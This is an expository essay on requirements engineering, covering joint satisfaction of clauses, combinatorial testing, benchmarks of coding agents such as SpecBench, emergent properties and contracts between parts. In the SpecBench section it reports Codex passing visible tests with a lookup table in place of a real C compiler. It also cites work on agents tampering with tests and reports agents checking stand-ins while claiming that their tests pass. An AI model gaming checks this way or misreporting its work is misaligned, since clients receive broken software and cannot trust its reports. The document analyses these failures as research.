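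The textbook excerpt calls the specification incomplete, while van Lamsweerde blames a false assumption, but both describe the same gap. If the false statement stays in D, the entailment holds and the fourth premise fails. If the engineers remove it, the entailment fails and they need another clause. Engineers can't change how a wet runway behaves, so they usually have to change the clauses. The Main Commission recommended that the manufacturer consider letting crews use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency even when the sensor conditions aren't met.

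The evidence that a requirements error caused the crash is weaker. The Main Commission names the crew's decisions as the cause, because they landed with a tailwind well over the 10-knot limit and didn't break off the landing when they still could have. It lists the design of the braking logic and poor information in the operating manual only as contributing factors. The delay probably still mattered. The plane covered 755 metres between the two recorded touchdowns, and the Commission calculated that it would have needed about 310 metres more than the runway offered to stop. We can't simply subtract one figure from the other, because the plane would not have braked at full strength on one gear.

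### Questioning the assumptions

In *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, van Lamsweerde attributes many missing requirements to a natural tendency to imagine systems in which nothing goes wrong. He proposes negating each assumption and asking what could make the negation true.

In one of his examples, a car releases its handbrake when the engine speed rises, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator. The negation of that assumption is that the engine speeds up while nobody is pressing the pedal. Switching on the air conditioning has this effect, so on a hot day the car could release its handbrake while the driver is still sitting there. An engineer who considered only the parts of the car obviously related to the handbrake would probably miss this.

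Some assumptions fail because people forget things. Van Lamsweerde and Letier (2003), in *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation*, refine the goals of a nuclear plant's emergency cooling system. Operators block the system during normal start-up and cool-down and must reset it afterwards. Negating the duty to reset gives "the operator forgets to reset". The repair is a new requirement that the software re-enable the system automatically once the water pressure rises above a set level, so a clause for the software partly replaces the assumption about the operator.

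The clinic's weakest assumption is that anyone who gives up an appointment cancels it on the page, because some patients will just not turn up. A cancellation link in each reminder would help, but no clause can make the page respond to a change of mind that nobody reports. Jackson describes a similar case, in which a lift customer wants the system to cancel a passenger's request if the passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment can't detect which passenger has left, so no software can meet the requirement until someone changes the equipment.

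### When the requirements are informal

One could object that hardly any of this applies to real requests, because entailment is a relation between statements with exact meanings and clients write in ordinary language. Jackson concedes much of this. He argues that any general statement about the world may have an unlimited number of exceptions, and that even a familiar word can be hard to pin down. For example, it isn't clear whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two planes on a busy shuttle service are flying one flight or two. The mismatch between the world and its description introduces an error that no later reasoning can remove. The clinic's "holds" is also unclear, since a patient who is halfway through the booking form may or may not hold the slot.

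Jackson recommends building descriptions from a small number of terms that people can apply reliably, and writing down how to recognise each one. He blames the lack of such a rule for part of the confusion in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel showed a valve as shut when it was open. The indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. "Shut" on that panel had the same defect as "free" in the clinic's table. A written rule for recognising a shut valve would have made the mistake much harder to overlook, though the description would still have been imperfect.

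Van Lamsweerde expects analysts to work with diagrams and plain definitions by default, and to reserve formal analysis for the critical parts.

The best support for using the check informally comes from *Requirement Progression in Problem Frames*, by Seater, Daniel Jackson and Gheyi. They start from a requirement about the world, for example that cars from different directions are never in an intersection at the same time, and restate it step by step until it mentions only the signals a controller sends. Each step adds an assumption, such as that drivers obey the lights, which a domain expert has to confirm.

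The method grew out of work on the control software of a proton therapy centre in Boston. The engineers there had volunteered a lot of information, but it wasn't enough to support an argument that the system was safe, and nobody had time to describe every part in full. When the researchers sketched the argument first, they could see which assumptions it needed and ask the engineers whether those were reasonable. They call this a big improvement on their earlier attempts, based on their experience at one site rather than a measured comparison. They consider the full technique most suitable for requirements that an analyst can state formally.

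The objection rules out treating an informal argument as a proof. It has much less force against using the argument to find gaps, because a counterexample in plain words is enough to show that a list falls short. The clinic's receptionist could have found one without formal logic if somebody had asked whether every line on the list could be true while a patient still couldn't book an open appointment. The clinic would have learned much less if the receptionist had found none, because people tend to overlook the same things when they check a list as when they write it.

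## Requirements that pass one at a time and fail in combination

Even if the receptionist found no gap in the list, the clinic would know only that the clauses are enough if the page satisfies all of them in everyday use. The second of the five premises, *joint satisfaction*, is that the delivered system satisfies all the clauses at once during real use. Testing each clause in isolation gives this premise very little support, and several experiments in 2026 measured how far agents' work falls short of it.

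### Two readings of "every clause passes"

A client who hears that every clause passes may take this to mean more than the tests showed.

The tests show that each clause holds in some situation, but the client needs all the clauses to hold together in every situation of use.

The tests show that each clause holds in at least one situation, but the client needs every clause to hold in every situation that arises in use. Two of the clinic's clauses are enough to show the difference.

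| Situation | "List free slots" | "Let a patient cancel" |
|---|---|---|
| Three new slots and no bookings | Holds, as its test showed | Nothing to cancel |
| One booking, which the patient has just cancelled | Fails | Holds, as its test showed |

Each clause was true in at least one tested row, so both pass. But one of them is false in the lower row, and the situation that row describes occurs about 20 times a week.

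A demonstration in which somebody books, cancels and lists appointments in one run would show that all the clauses hold together in at least one situation. That is much better evidence than six separate tests, but it would not cover a patient who cancels after the reminder has gone out, or two patients who pick the same slot at the same moment.

### How many combinations there are

The clinic's six clauses form 15 pairs and 20 triples, and the agent's tests covered hardly any of them. A specification with 20 features has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Going to 40 features doubles the number of isolated tests but raises the number of pairs to 780 and triples to 9,880. Order also matters, because cancelling and then listing is a different test from listing and then cancelling. Counting each order separately doubles the pairs and multiplies the triples by six.

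Most software failures seem to need only a few conditions at once, so these numbers are less hopeless than they look. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and counted the conditions needed to trigger each failure. In their example, a microwave oven fails when the power is on "High" and the timer is set to 20 minutes, which counts as two conditions. They compared the results with earlier studies of other software, and no failure in any of the data needed more than six conditions. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) give the cumulative figures in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*.

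| Software | One condition | Two or fewer | Three or fewer | Most needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA data system | 68% | 93% | 98% | 4 |
| Recalled medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 4 |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 6 |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 6 |
| Network protocols | 17% | 62% | 87% | 5 |

Tests that vary one condition at a time could at best have triggered the failures in the first column. They could not have triggered the other 32% to 83%, depending on the software. Testing every pair of conditions would have triggered most of those.

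Covering the combinations also takes fewer tests than there are combinations, because each test covers many of them. Suppose a program has ten on/off settings. They form 120 triples, and each triple can take eight values, which makes 960 cases to cover. Every test sets all ten settings, so it covers 120 cases. Eight tests would be enough if no two overlapped, and Kuhn and colleagues print a set of 13 that covers all 960 cases. Testing every combination of all ten settings would take 1,024 tests. The number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings, but it grows much faster with the number of values per setting and the size of the combinations. For 20 inputs with ten values each, the 2004 paper estimates that covering every combination of four could take about 20,000 tests, which is feasible only if the tests are generated automatically.

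NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page that the US standards institute last updated in 2024, calls this pattern the "interaction rule" and reports that nearly all failures involve six factors or fewer. The rule may not carry over directly to a list of clauses. The studies counted conditions on inputs, and two interacting conditions can belong to the same feature. They could also count only failures that somebody had noticed and described well enough, which for the medical devices meant 109 of 342 recalls. People wrote all of this software, and code from agents may fail differently.

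Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. This is the most important caveat for the clinic, because "booked", "cancelled" and "listed" are actions that happen in some order, rather than switches to set. The fault appears only in one order. The 2010 guide has a separate chapter on covering sequences.

### A benchmark with two sets of tests

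SpecBench, which Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI published in May 2026, measures joint satisfaction in agents' work more directly. Its 30 programming tasks range from a JSON parser, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent receives a specification, some starter code and a set of visible, isolated tests that it can run while it works. A hidden set consists mainly of *composition tests*, which use several specified features together and add no new requirements. The specification states that the software will be used this way. A reference program passes both sets, so it is possible to pass them all.

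The measure is the difference between two pass rates:

> Δ = s_val − s_test

Here s_val is the share of visible tests that the finished program passes, and s_test is the share of hidden tests it passes. A program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 38 points. A bad program can also have a small gap, since one that doesn't run at all fails every test and has a gap of zero.

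The study covers about 2,000 runs of three coding agents: Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source tool OpenCode with models from several Chinese developers. Each agent worked inside an outer loop that selected which version of the program to revise next. The simplest loop, Linear, always revises the latest version. Autoresearch does the same but keeps the version with the best visible score. AIDE builds a tree of versions and branches from the most promising one.

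In most settings the visible scores came close to 100%, while the hidden scores varied widely. The gap between the two was 43 to 48 points for Claude Code under all three loops. Codex did best on the hidden tests with AIDE and had its largest gap with Autoresearch, whereas OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. The choice of loop therefore matters, but none of the three reliably prevented a large gap.

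Longer searches didn't close the gap either, and the worst cases often got worse. In an earlier experiment that Zhao and colleagues include in an appendix, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. In 73.8% of attempts, the program ran faster by itself but either failed in the training job it belonged to or didn't speed that job up. The difference between the success rates for the program alone and within the training job grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

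In SpecBench, the gap tended to grow with program size. The 90th percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference code. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The fit is weak, with an R² of 0.21 where 1 would be perfect, so length alone is a poor predictor of the gap for a given program.

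Zhao and colleagues suggest that the connections inside a program multiply faster than the tests of single features do. Their averages support this. The small tasks have 53 visible tests for about 5,100 lines of reference code, and the large ones have 54 for about 45,600, which is almost nine times as much code per visible test. Some of the trend may reflect thinner testing, which would be easier to fix than a problem with large programs themselves.

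Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test results. The comparison ranks models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, which is only a rough stand-in for programming ability. All the models did about equally well on the visible tests and differed only on the hidden ones. A client who compared a cheap model with an expensive one by their visible results would see no reason to pay more. Even the strongest models in the study had a gap, though its size has probably changed with newer models.

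### What goes wrong inside the program

The commonest failure in SpecBench is what Zhao and colleagues call *feature isolation*, and their example is a program that answers queries in the database language SQL. Suppose a company keeps its employees in one table, with a department number for each, and the names of the departments in another. Somebody wants the names of all departments with more than ten employees. The query has to do three things:

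1. JOIN the two tables, so that each employee's row also has the department's name.
2. GROUP the rows BY that name.
3. Keep only the groups HAVING more than ten rows.

The agent had written separate code for each of these operations, and each piece passed its visible tests. But the grouping code could not find columns that the join added. It could group employees by any column in their own table, such as department number, but not by department name. The program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones.

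The clinic's page has the same kind of fault, but one line fixes it. The database needs a much larger fix because it has no shared record of which columns exist at each stage of a query, and every operation would have to read and update such a record. An agent that adds a special case for each failing query may never build one.

A few programs failed because the agent had cheated. On the C compiler task, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The "compiler" it submitted looked up each program in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

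Zhao and colleagues also ran the C compiler task's tests on the compiler that Carlini's 16 agents had built, and it failed for a different reason. They describe it as the product of continuous human supervision, but Carlini describes the agents as working without active human intervention, so the human guidance seems to have come mainly through the tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It passed over 97% of the tests on valid programs that combine features, so its parts worked together well. Nearly all of its failures were on programs that a C compiler should reject. For example, it accepted a program that defines the same variable twice and another that uses `break` outside a loop.

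The agents had developed the compiler against a large public collection of valid C programs. The hidden set has 61 tests with invalid programs, and the reported rates imply that the compiler failed more than 40 of them. Testing more combinations of valid programs would not have exposed this fault, because the missing tests were ones with invalid programs.

This case also shows that the gap on the compiler task measures more than failures in combination. About a fifth of the task's 299 hidden tests check invalid programs, while the visible tests cover ordinary language features. A compiler that handled every valid program perfectly but never rejected an invalid one would still have a gap of about 20 points. Also, 150 of the hidden tests come from a public collection Carlini's agents had used, so they were hardly new to this compiler. If it passed all of those, it passed about 66% of the rest.

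### Showing the agent some composition tests

An obvious remedy is to add composition tests to the visible set. Zhao and colleagues tried this in two steps, first adding tests that combine features and then adding ones about as hard as the hidden tests, while keeping the hidden set the same. On the SQL database, adding composition tests reduced the gap from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points. On several other tasks, it barely changed.

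Their explanation is that composition tests help an agent that could have built the right thing but had no indication that it should. The tests don't help when the combination is too hard for the agent, and they may do harm when the parts are so interdependent that a fix for one test breaks another. This is plausible, and it fits the SQL case, where an agent that sees a joined and grouped query fail has a good reason to build the common record of columns.

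The numbers behind the SQL result are small. The task has 15 visible tests and 11 hidden ones, so a single hidden test is worth 9 points. If the visible score stayed the same, the whole improvement comes to about three tests. (The 35-point starting gap is also a different figure from the 65-point gap of the program described above.)

The gap is an awkward measure for this experiment because adding tests to the visible set changes s_val as well as the program. Suppose an agent passes all 15 isolated tests and 40% of the hidden tests, for a gap of 60 points. Suppose we then add 15 composition tests to the visible set, and the agent passes six of them without changing its program. It now passes 21 of 30 visible tests, or 70%, and the gap has halved to 30 points. The program is no better, though the client benefits from knowing that it has a problem. The hidden pass rate before and after would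 be more useful to a client than the gap.

### Whether this is reward hacking

Zhao and colleagues call every positive gap *reward hacking*, a machine learning term for improving a measured score at the expense of the goal it is meant to represent. This definition doesn't require intent. The visible tests were the only score the loops had, and a loop that selects a lookup table over a real compiler is optimizing that score at the expense of the goal.

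The name fits most of the other failures less well. Zhao and colleagues say that feature isolation is not deliberate and that deliberate exploits were rare. Composition tests are also harder than isolated ones, so we would expect a gap even without hacking, just as a student can answer an exam's easy questions and miss the hard ones without hacking the exam. Stronger models have smaller gaps, which fits this explanation at least as well as it fits hacking.

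Giving an agent the same specification without any visible tests could show whether those tests made the program worse or only failed to show how bad it was. If the agent then scored higher on the hidden tests, the visible tests would have drawn it away from the specification, and "hacking" would be a fair word. An unchanged score would mean that the visible tests had distorted nothing.

Other work suggests that hidden tests are poor at detecting hacking in the narrower sense. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of catching coding agents that cheat. A language model judge was very good at spotting the clear cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. The tasks let agents tamper with the tests, and tampering leaves much better evidence of cheating than a missing connection between two features does.

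"Composition gap" would be a more accurate name for most of what SpecBench measures, apart from mixed cases like the C compiler. The name affects what a client does next. A client whose agent cheats needs monitoring and perhaps a different model, while a client whose agent builds features separately needs tests that use the features together. Those tests would also catch the lookup table.

### Whether the failing clause was ever met

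A strict reader could argue that this topic depends on using "met" loosely. On this view, a database that can't group by a joined column doesn't support grouping, and a page that hides a free slot doesn't list free slots. The requirements didn't fail in combination, because the deliverable never met at least one of them, even though that requirement's test passed.

This is logically correct. "In every situation, every clause holds" means the same as "every clause holds in every situation", so satisfying the clauses jointly just means satisfying each one in every situation. This also favours the client in practice. A contractor can't defend the database by pointing to the passed test, because the clause covered more than the test did.

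Even under the strict reading of "met", the client can't infer from passed tests that the deliverable is acceptable. The client knows only which tests passed, and each pass covers one situation or a handful. If every clause is met in the strict sense, meaning that it holds in every situation, then all the clauses are satisfied jointly, but no isolated test can establish that a clause is met in that sense.

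It is also not always clear which clause to call unmet. The clinic's programmer could repair the page in either the cancelling code or the listing code, and the database's author could change either how joins report their columns or how grouping looks for them. When clauses conflict, as in the laptop with ten requirements, every laptop breaks at least one of them, but the designer chooses which. If the designer keeps the full-size ports and the laptop is too heavy as a result, it would be odd to blame the weight limit, because the fault in that case belongs to the whole set of requirements.

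### Requirements that arrive one at a time

SpecBench gives the agent the whole specification at the start. Clients often add requirements after trying a first version, and each addition can break something that already worked. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra, on this problem, using 61 tasks in existing software projects. Each task has between two and eight stages. At each stage, a simulated user asks for something new or, if a check fails, reports the failure and allows up to two corrections. A task counts as complete only if the final version meets every requirement from every stage and the project's original functions still work, so the benchmark measures joint satisfaction as far as tests can check it.

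The models completed 64.1% of the tasks on average, and the best of them, GPT-6 Astra, completed 72.1%. The models scored higher on separate requirements, and those scores ranked them in a different order. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash met 86.5% of the requirement groups in an average task but completed 70.5% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra met 82.2% of the groups but completed more tasks. A client who counted passed requirements would have picked the wrong model for complete deliveries, although the two models differ by only one task out of 61.

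Joint satisfaction failed in several ways during the work:

| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| The agent met a newly revealed requirement at the first attempt, but another stated requirement was unmet | 76 of 717 cases (10.6%) |
| The agent repaired one failed requirement, but another was still unmet | 19 of 91 (20.9%) |
| A requirement that had worked failed at a later check | 73 of 642 (11.4%) |

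In one run, the model Grok 4.6 repaired the first stage of a chat application after a failure report, then introduced a crash while working on the second. It added user profiles, status displays and colour themes over the remaining stages, but the crash remained in the final version, which met one of six requirements. Each new feature may have looked like progress to someone who read only the latest change.

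Feng and colleagues then examined all 263 runs that ended in failure. In 198 of them (75.3%), the agent either skipped a relevant check along the path a user would take or checked a stand-in. A typical stand-in is an internal routine for merging data. The agent writes a test for it that passes, but the part of the program that users reach still calls the old code. This adds to the problem with isolated tests, because the agent chose the isolated test itself.

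Because the review covered only failed runs, the 75.3% doesn't show that skipping the check caused the failures. Agents may skip the same checks about as often in runs that succeed, in which case the figure would do little to explain why runs fail. It does show that an agent's report that its tests passed is weak evidence, since most of these failed runs had no sound check of what the user would do.

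Failures on the hardest tasks often resembled the clinic's. On the nine tasks that no model completed, the reviewers attributed 32.4% of failures to parts of the program having inconsistent versions of shared information, such as a list of registered components, compared with only 2.6% on tasks that at least one model completed. The attribution is less certain for the nine unsolved tasks because the reviewers had no successful run to compare with. Still, models now seem able to make most repairs that are confined to one place in the program, and the failures that remain on the hardest tasks often involve inconsistencies between several places.

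The same agents completed more of the tasks when the requirements came in stages, even without failure reports: 51.6%, compared with 40.3% when they received everything at once and had a single session. The staged runs also gave the agents more turns to work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. Still, it gives a client little reason to expect that providing a complete list at the start will keep requirements from failing in combination.

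### Work split between agents

So far one agent has written all the parts, and it could in principle have looked at the other half of the program. When two agents divide the work, neither sees the other's choices. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested this in March on 51 small programming tasks. Each task was to write a Python class, which bundles data with the functions that use it. Two agents each wrote half of the functions without communicating, and a script joined the halves.

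Such halves fit together only if both agents store the data in the same form. One might keep records in an ordered list while the other expects a dictionary, which finds each record by a key. Each function can be correct on its own and still fail on the other agent's data. The experiment induced this mismatch by instructing one agent to prefer lists and the other to prefer dictionaries. It also varied how much detail the specification gave. The most detailed version might give both agents the instruction to add an item to the "job_listings" list. A vaguer one would give only the instruction to publish positions, and the barest gave only the functions' names and inputs.

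| Specification | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full description with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Names and inputs only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

The figures are average shares of tests passed. More detail in the specification helped both arrangements by a similar amount, and the pair stayed about 30 percentage points behind the single agent at every level of detail. Part of the gap arose because the single agent could see the code that sets up the shared data and the pair couldn't. When both arrangements could see that code and had the full specification, the single agent passed 88.4% of tests and the pair passed 70.8%.

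Chacón Sartori attributes the remaining difference to writing the parts independently rather than to the planted preferences. The experiment doesn't quite support this, because the two agents had opposite preferences in that comparison too. A pair without them would probably have clashed less often. The tests also used older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. So the result is better evidence of how separate work fails than of how often it fails in ordinary projects.

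In a follow-up, a third agent merged class halves that the first two had written from names and inputs alone. With no further information, its merged classes passed 52.7% of the tests, and giving it a list of the conflicts between the halves didn't change that. With the full specification, it reached 88.9%, about the same as one agent working alone. Adding the conflict list to the full specification lowered the result to 82.3%.

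The paper concludes that a full specification is enough to recover from a failed division of work. Another explanation is that the merging agent, given the full specification, more or less rewrote the class, since a single agent with that specification scores about the same when it writes the class from scratch. Either way, an agent gains little from knowing that two halves disagree if it doesn't know which one is right.

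## Properties that belong only to the whole system

The merging agent did well once it had the full specification, because that settled how each function should behave. But clients also want *system-wide properties* such as response time, safety and privacy, which belong only to the whole system and which no rule about a single function can provide. If the goal includes one of these, the third premise requires clauses about the parts, together with the domain assumptions, to entail something about the whole. How feasible that is depends on the property.

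### What "emergent" means

A property of the whole is *emergent* if it depends on how the parts interact. The test is whether the property can change when every part stays the same and only the connections between them change. A laptop's weight is the same however its components are arranged, so it is system-wide but not emergent. A web page's load time is emergent because three database queries usually take longer one after another than all at once.

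People also use "emergent" to mean "surprising", but surprise depends on the observer. A double booking that surprises the clinic's receptionist may be routine to an experienced programmer. An engineer who knows the parts and their connections can often predict an emergent property quite accurately, but a list of clauses that covers only the parts leaves out the connections they need for this.

### How far the properties can be split

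System-wide properties differ in how easily an engineer can turn them into clauses for the parts.

| Kind of property | Example | What makes it hold for the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Weight, delay | The parts' shares add up to no more than the limit |
| Invariant across parts | No two patients hold the same slot | Every operation preserves it, and operations on the same data take turns |
| Property that joining can destroy | Outsiders learn nothing about a secret | Each part meets a stricter condition, or someone checks the joined system |

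Weight is the easiest whole-system property to divide into component limits. If the limits for a laptop's components add up to 900 grams and every component meets its limit, the laptop weighs at most 900 grams. These limits are stricter than necessary, since a laptop can still meet the 900-gram goal if its battery is 10 grams over its limit and its case is 50 grams under.

An *invariant* is a statement that stays true while a system runs, such as "no slot is booked twice." Suppose the clinic's booking code first reads whether a slot is free and then marks it as taken. If two patients pick ten o'clock at the same moment, and both requests read the slot as free before either marks it as taken, both patients get the appointment. The code never double-books when it handles one request at a time, so an isolated test would pass however often the agent ran it.

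An engineer can still prove the invariant in pieces. It holds at the start, when nobody has booked anything, and each booking or cancellation, run alone, preserves it. It therefore always holds if operations on the same slot run one at a time. This last condition concerns how operations interact, and the database can enforce it by refusing a second booking for the same slot. With that one clause about the shared data, an engineer can verify this emergent property by checking each operation separately.

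Secrecy is harder. Suppose the clinic wants to keep a patient's test result from outsiders. One program flips a coin, publishes the outcome and passes it to a second program. The second program compares the coin flip with the test result and publishes "match" or "no match".

| Coin | Test result | Second program publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Positive | Match |
| Heads | Negative | No match |
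| Tails | Positive | No match |
| Tails | Negative | Match |

The first program never handles the test result. The second program's output reveals nothing by itself, because "match" is equally likely for a positive and a negative patient. But anyone who sees both outputs can work out the result.

Daryl McCullough found this problem in a definition of security in the late 1980s. Roughly, a system met the definition if outsiders could have made the same observations whatever secret activity took place inside it. McCullough showed that two systems could each meet it and still leak secrets when connected. He also proposed a stricter condition, called *restrictiveness*, that still holds when systems that meet it are connected. Designers can therefore sometimes ensure secrecy by checking each part separately, but they then have to reject some parts that would be safe on their own.

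Ordinary tests are also bad at finding such leaks, and *Hyperproperties* (Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider, 2010) explains why. Most requirements concern one run of a program at a time, so one bad run is enough to show a violation. A *hyperproperty* concerns the whole set of possible runs. When a positive patient's result produces "heads, match", nothing in that run is wrong. The outputs leak the result because no negative patient's result could produce them, and a tester can see this only by comparing runs with different secrets. Clarkson and Schneider also count average response time as a hyperproperty, since one slow request doesn't show that the average is too high.

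### A budget for response time

Suppose a client wants 95% of requests to finish within one second. Each request goes through five steps in sequence, so an engineer writes five clauses, each requiring one step to finish within 200 milliseconds for 95% of requests. The times add up to one second, and each percentage matches the client's.

If the steps are slow independently of each other, the share of requests for which all five meet their limits is:

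> 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

This looks like a refutation of the budget, but a request can finish in time even if a step overruns, because the other steps may have time to spare. It also can't prove that the goal holds, since the clauses put no limit on how slow the slow cases are. Two systems that meet all five clauses can have quite different results:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
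| Each step's usual time | 100 ms | 190 ms |
| Each step's time in the slow 5% of cases | 400 ms | 400 ms |
| Total with no slow step | 500 ms | 950 ms |
| Total with one slow step | 800 ms | 1,160 ms |
| Total with two slow steps | 1,100 ms | 1,370 ms |
| Requests within one second | 97.7% | 77.4% |

System A meets the client's goal, but system B misses it badly. The five clauses don't entail the goal, so the third premise is false for this specification even when the product happens to be fast enough.

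Independence between the steps is a further assumption. If the slow cases never coincide, 25% of requests have a slow step, and the clauses guarantee only that the other 75% finish in time. If the same 5% of requests are slow at every step, the other 95% finish in time and the goal holds. Under a stricter budget, where each step meets its limit for 99% of requests, at most 5% of requests can have a slow step, whether or not the slow cases coincide.

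Siu (2008), of the contractor Northrop Grumman, warned defence engineers in the talk *The Challenges of Requirements Decomposition* that stricter clauses take more testing. Siu's example is a system that must do something 99% of the time. Siu splits this into 99.95% for one component and 99.05% for another, since 0.9995 × 0.9905 is just over 0.99. Siu estimates that it takes at least 100 test runs to tell 99% from 98%, and at least 10,000 to tell 99.99% from 99.98%. Checking the first component's 99.95% to the last digit would also take about 10,000 runs, although the client never asked for that precision. The multiplication again assumes that the components fail independently.

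Siu's timing example limits a system to ten seconds and allots three, four and two seconds to its three components, leaving one second in reserve. This works when the components run well within their limits. In a tighter version, the components typically take 2.5, 4 and 1.9 seconds, or 8.4 in total, but 4, 5 and 3 seconds at worst. Each component can exceed its own limit, even though the system usually finishes within ten seconds. Siu recommends asking the customer to drop the component tests and time the whole system.

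That is sensible if the client cares about the total. But the three worst cases add up to 12 seconds, so a few timings under easy conditions would prove little. Siu also describes a sensor system in which background conditions affect two of the three times in the total. Both will probably be slow at the same time, so a test of the whole system needs to include those conditions.

### Accidents without a broken part

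Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety is an emergent property of the whole system and that engineers mistakenly treat it as a matter of reliable parts. The trade magazine *Control* quotes her view that accidents increasingly occur "even though nothing failed". *STPA Primer*, a guide to a hazard analysis method based on her theory, distinguishes *component failure accidents*, in which a part breaks, from *component interaction accidents*, which can come from design flaws or unsafe interactions. More reliable parts can prevent the first kind, but they don't help when the parts already do what their specifications require. Leveson instead proposes writing safety as constraints on the behaviour of the whole system and designing controls to enforce them.

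*Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, a set of slides on this theory, includes the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander among its examples. The spacecraft was due to land on 3 December 1999 and never made contact. The main account is JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory appointed. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board couldn't rule out other causes, but it had little doubt about the probable one:

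1. About 1,500 metres above the surface, the lander's three legs unfolded. The jolt made a sensor in at least one leg signal touchdown for a few milliseconds, which was normal for these sensors.
2. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds. After two touchdown readings in a row, it stored the value "true" for that leg.
3. At 40 metres, the software checked for sensors stuck on "touchdown". The false signal had ended long before, so the sensor passed.
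4. The software then began to act on touchdown signals. It found the stored "true", shut down the engines, and the lander fell, hitting the ground at about 20 metres per second.

A single line of code that reset the stored value would have prevented this. The engineers of the next lander added that line.

The system-level requirements did contain a rule against early shutdown. JPL traced what happened to it when engineers wrote the software specification.

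| Requirement for the whole system | In the software specification? |
|---|---|
| Read the sensors 100 times a second, starting before entry into the atmosphere | Yes |
| Don't use the readings until 12 metres above the surface (later 40) | No |
| Test each sensor before use and ignore any that has failed | Yes |
| Accept a touchdown after two readings in a row from one sensor | Yes |

The first two rows were parts of one numbered requirement. INCOSE's rule would have made them separate requirements, each with its own link to the software, and the missing one would probably have been easier to notice. Even the system-level rule didn't mention the false signals it was partly meant to guard against.

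The unit tests covered the requirements in the software specification, so they didn't cover the rule that was missing from it. The engineers also tested a sensor stuck on "touchdown". The software correctly ignored it, which gave them some confidence, but nobody tested a signal that came and went. In June 1998 they unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running, but the sensors had been miswired because of a mistake in a drawing, so the software received no signal. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but they didn't unfold the legs again.

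Some people on the project had seen the false signal in a test of the legs on 16 June 1997, two weeks before a review of the touchdown code. The engineer responsible for the sensors didn't attend the review. Shortly before the landing, a team of experts listed early engine shutdown as a possible failure, but the contractor's description of the software and its tests reassured them. The fault was discovered after the loss, when an engineer testing the next lander pressed a "touchdown" button too early, let go, and later saw the engines shut down.

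The case supports Leveson's main claim. The sensors behaved as they usually did, and the software met every touchdown requirement in its own specification. Whether the engines kept running until touchdown depended on how the legs and the software worked together. Requirements for separate parts can still help, because one more sentence in the software specification might have saved the lander. JPL thought that testing the software against that sentence could have caught the fault. The claim that such accidents are becoming more common would need evidence from many accidents.

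### Contracts between parts

An engineer can reply to Leveson that the parts' specifications were too thin, and that better ones would have covered the interaction. An *assume-guarantee contract* states what a part assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. For the lander, two lines would have been enough to expose the problem:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
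|---|---|---|
| Leg sensor | The leg unfolds and lands normally | It signals touchdown on landing, and may also do so for 5 to 33 milliseconds as the leg unfolds |
| Landing software | A sensor gives two touchdown readings in a row only on the ground | The engines run until touchdown |

Two readings 10 milliseconds apart can both fall within a 33-millisecond false signal, so the sensor's guarantee doesn't support the software's assumption. A reviewer could see this without running anything, but only if the sensor's engineer writes down the false signal. On the real project, that knowledge seems not to have reached the software team.

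In software, the assumption is called a *precondition* and the guarantee a *postcondition*. Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, explain that a verifier checks each function's code assuming its precondition holds. Where one function calls another, the verifier checks that the caller has established the called function's precondition, then relies on that function's postcondition. It doesn't have to re-examine the called function's code, so the work grows with the number of functions and calls rather than with the number of combinations.

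Contracts work best for invariants. They can also handle totals, if each part guarantees a hard limit or a high enough percentage. Secrecy needs stricter guarantees, as McCullough showed. Engineers also have to watch for circular guarantees. If two programs each guarantee to reply once the other has replied, both can meet their contracts without either ever replying. Circular assumptions are much riskier for guarantees that something good eventually happens than for guarantees that nothing bad happens. For the second kind, an engineer can often show that no part is the first to break its guarantee.

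Writing the contracts is the main burden. Li and Song call it a central obstacle to the use of formal verification. A failed proof may mean only that someone left out an assumption. Some designs need fewer contracts because each requirement depends on a separate part, but Navarro, Leveson and Lundqvist consider complete separation impractical for most complex control systems (*Reducing the Effects of Requirements Changes through System Design*).

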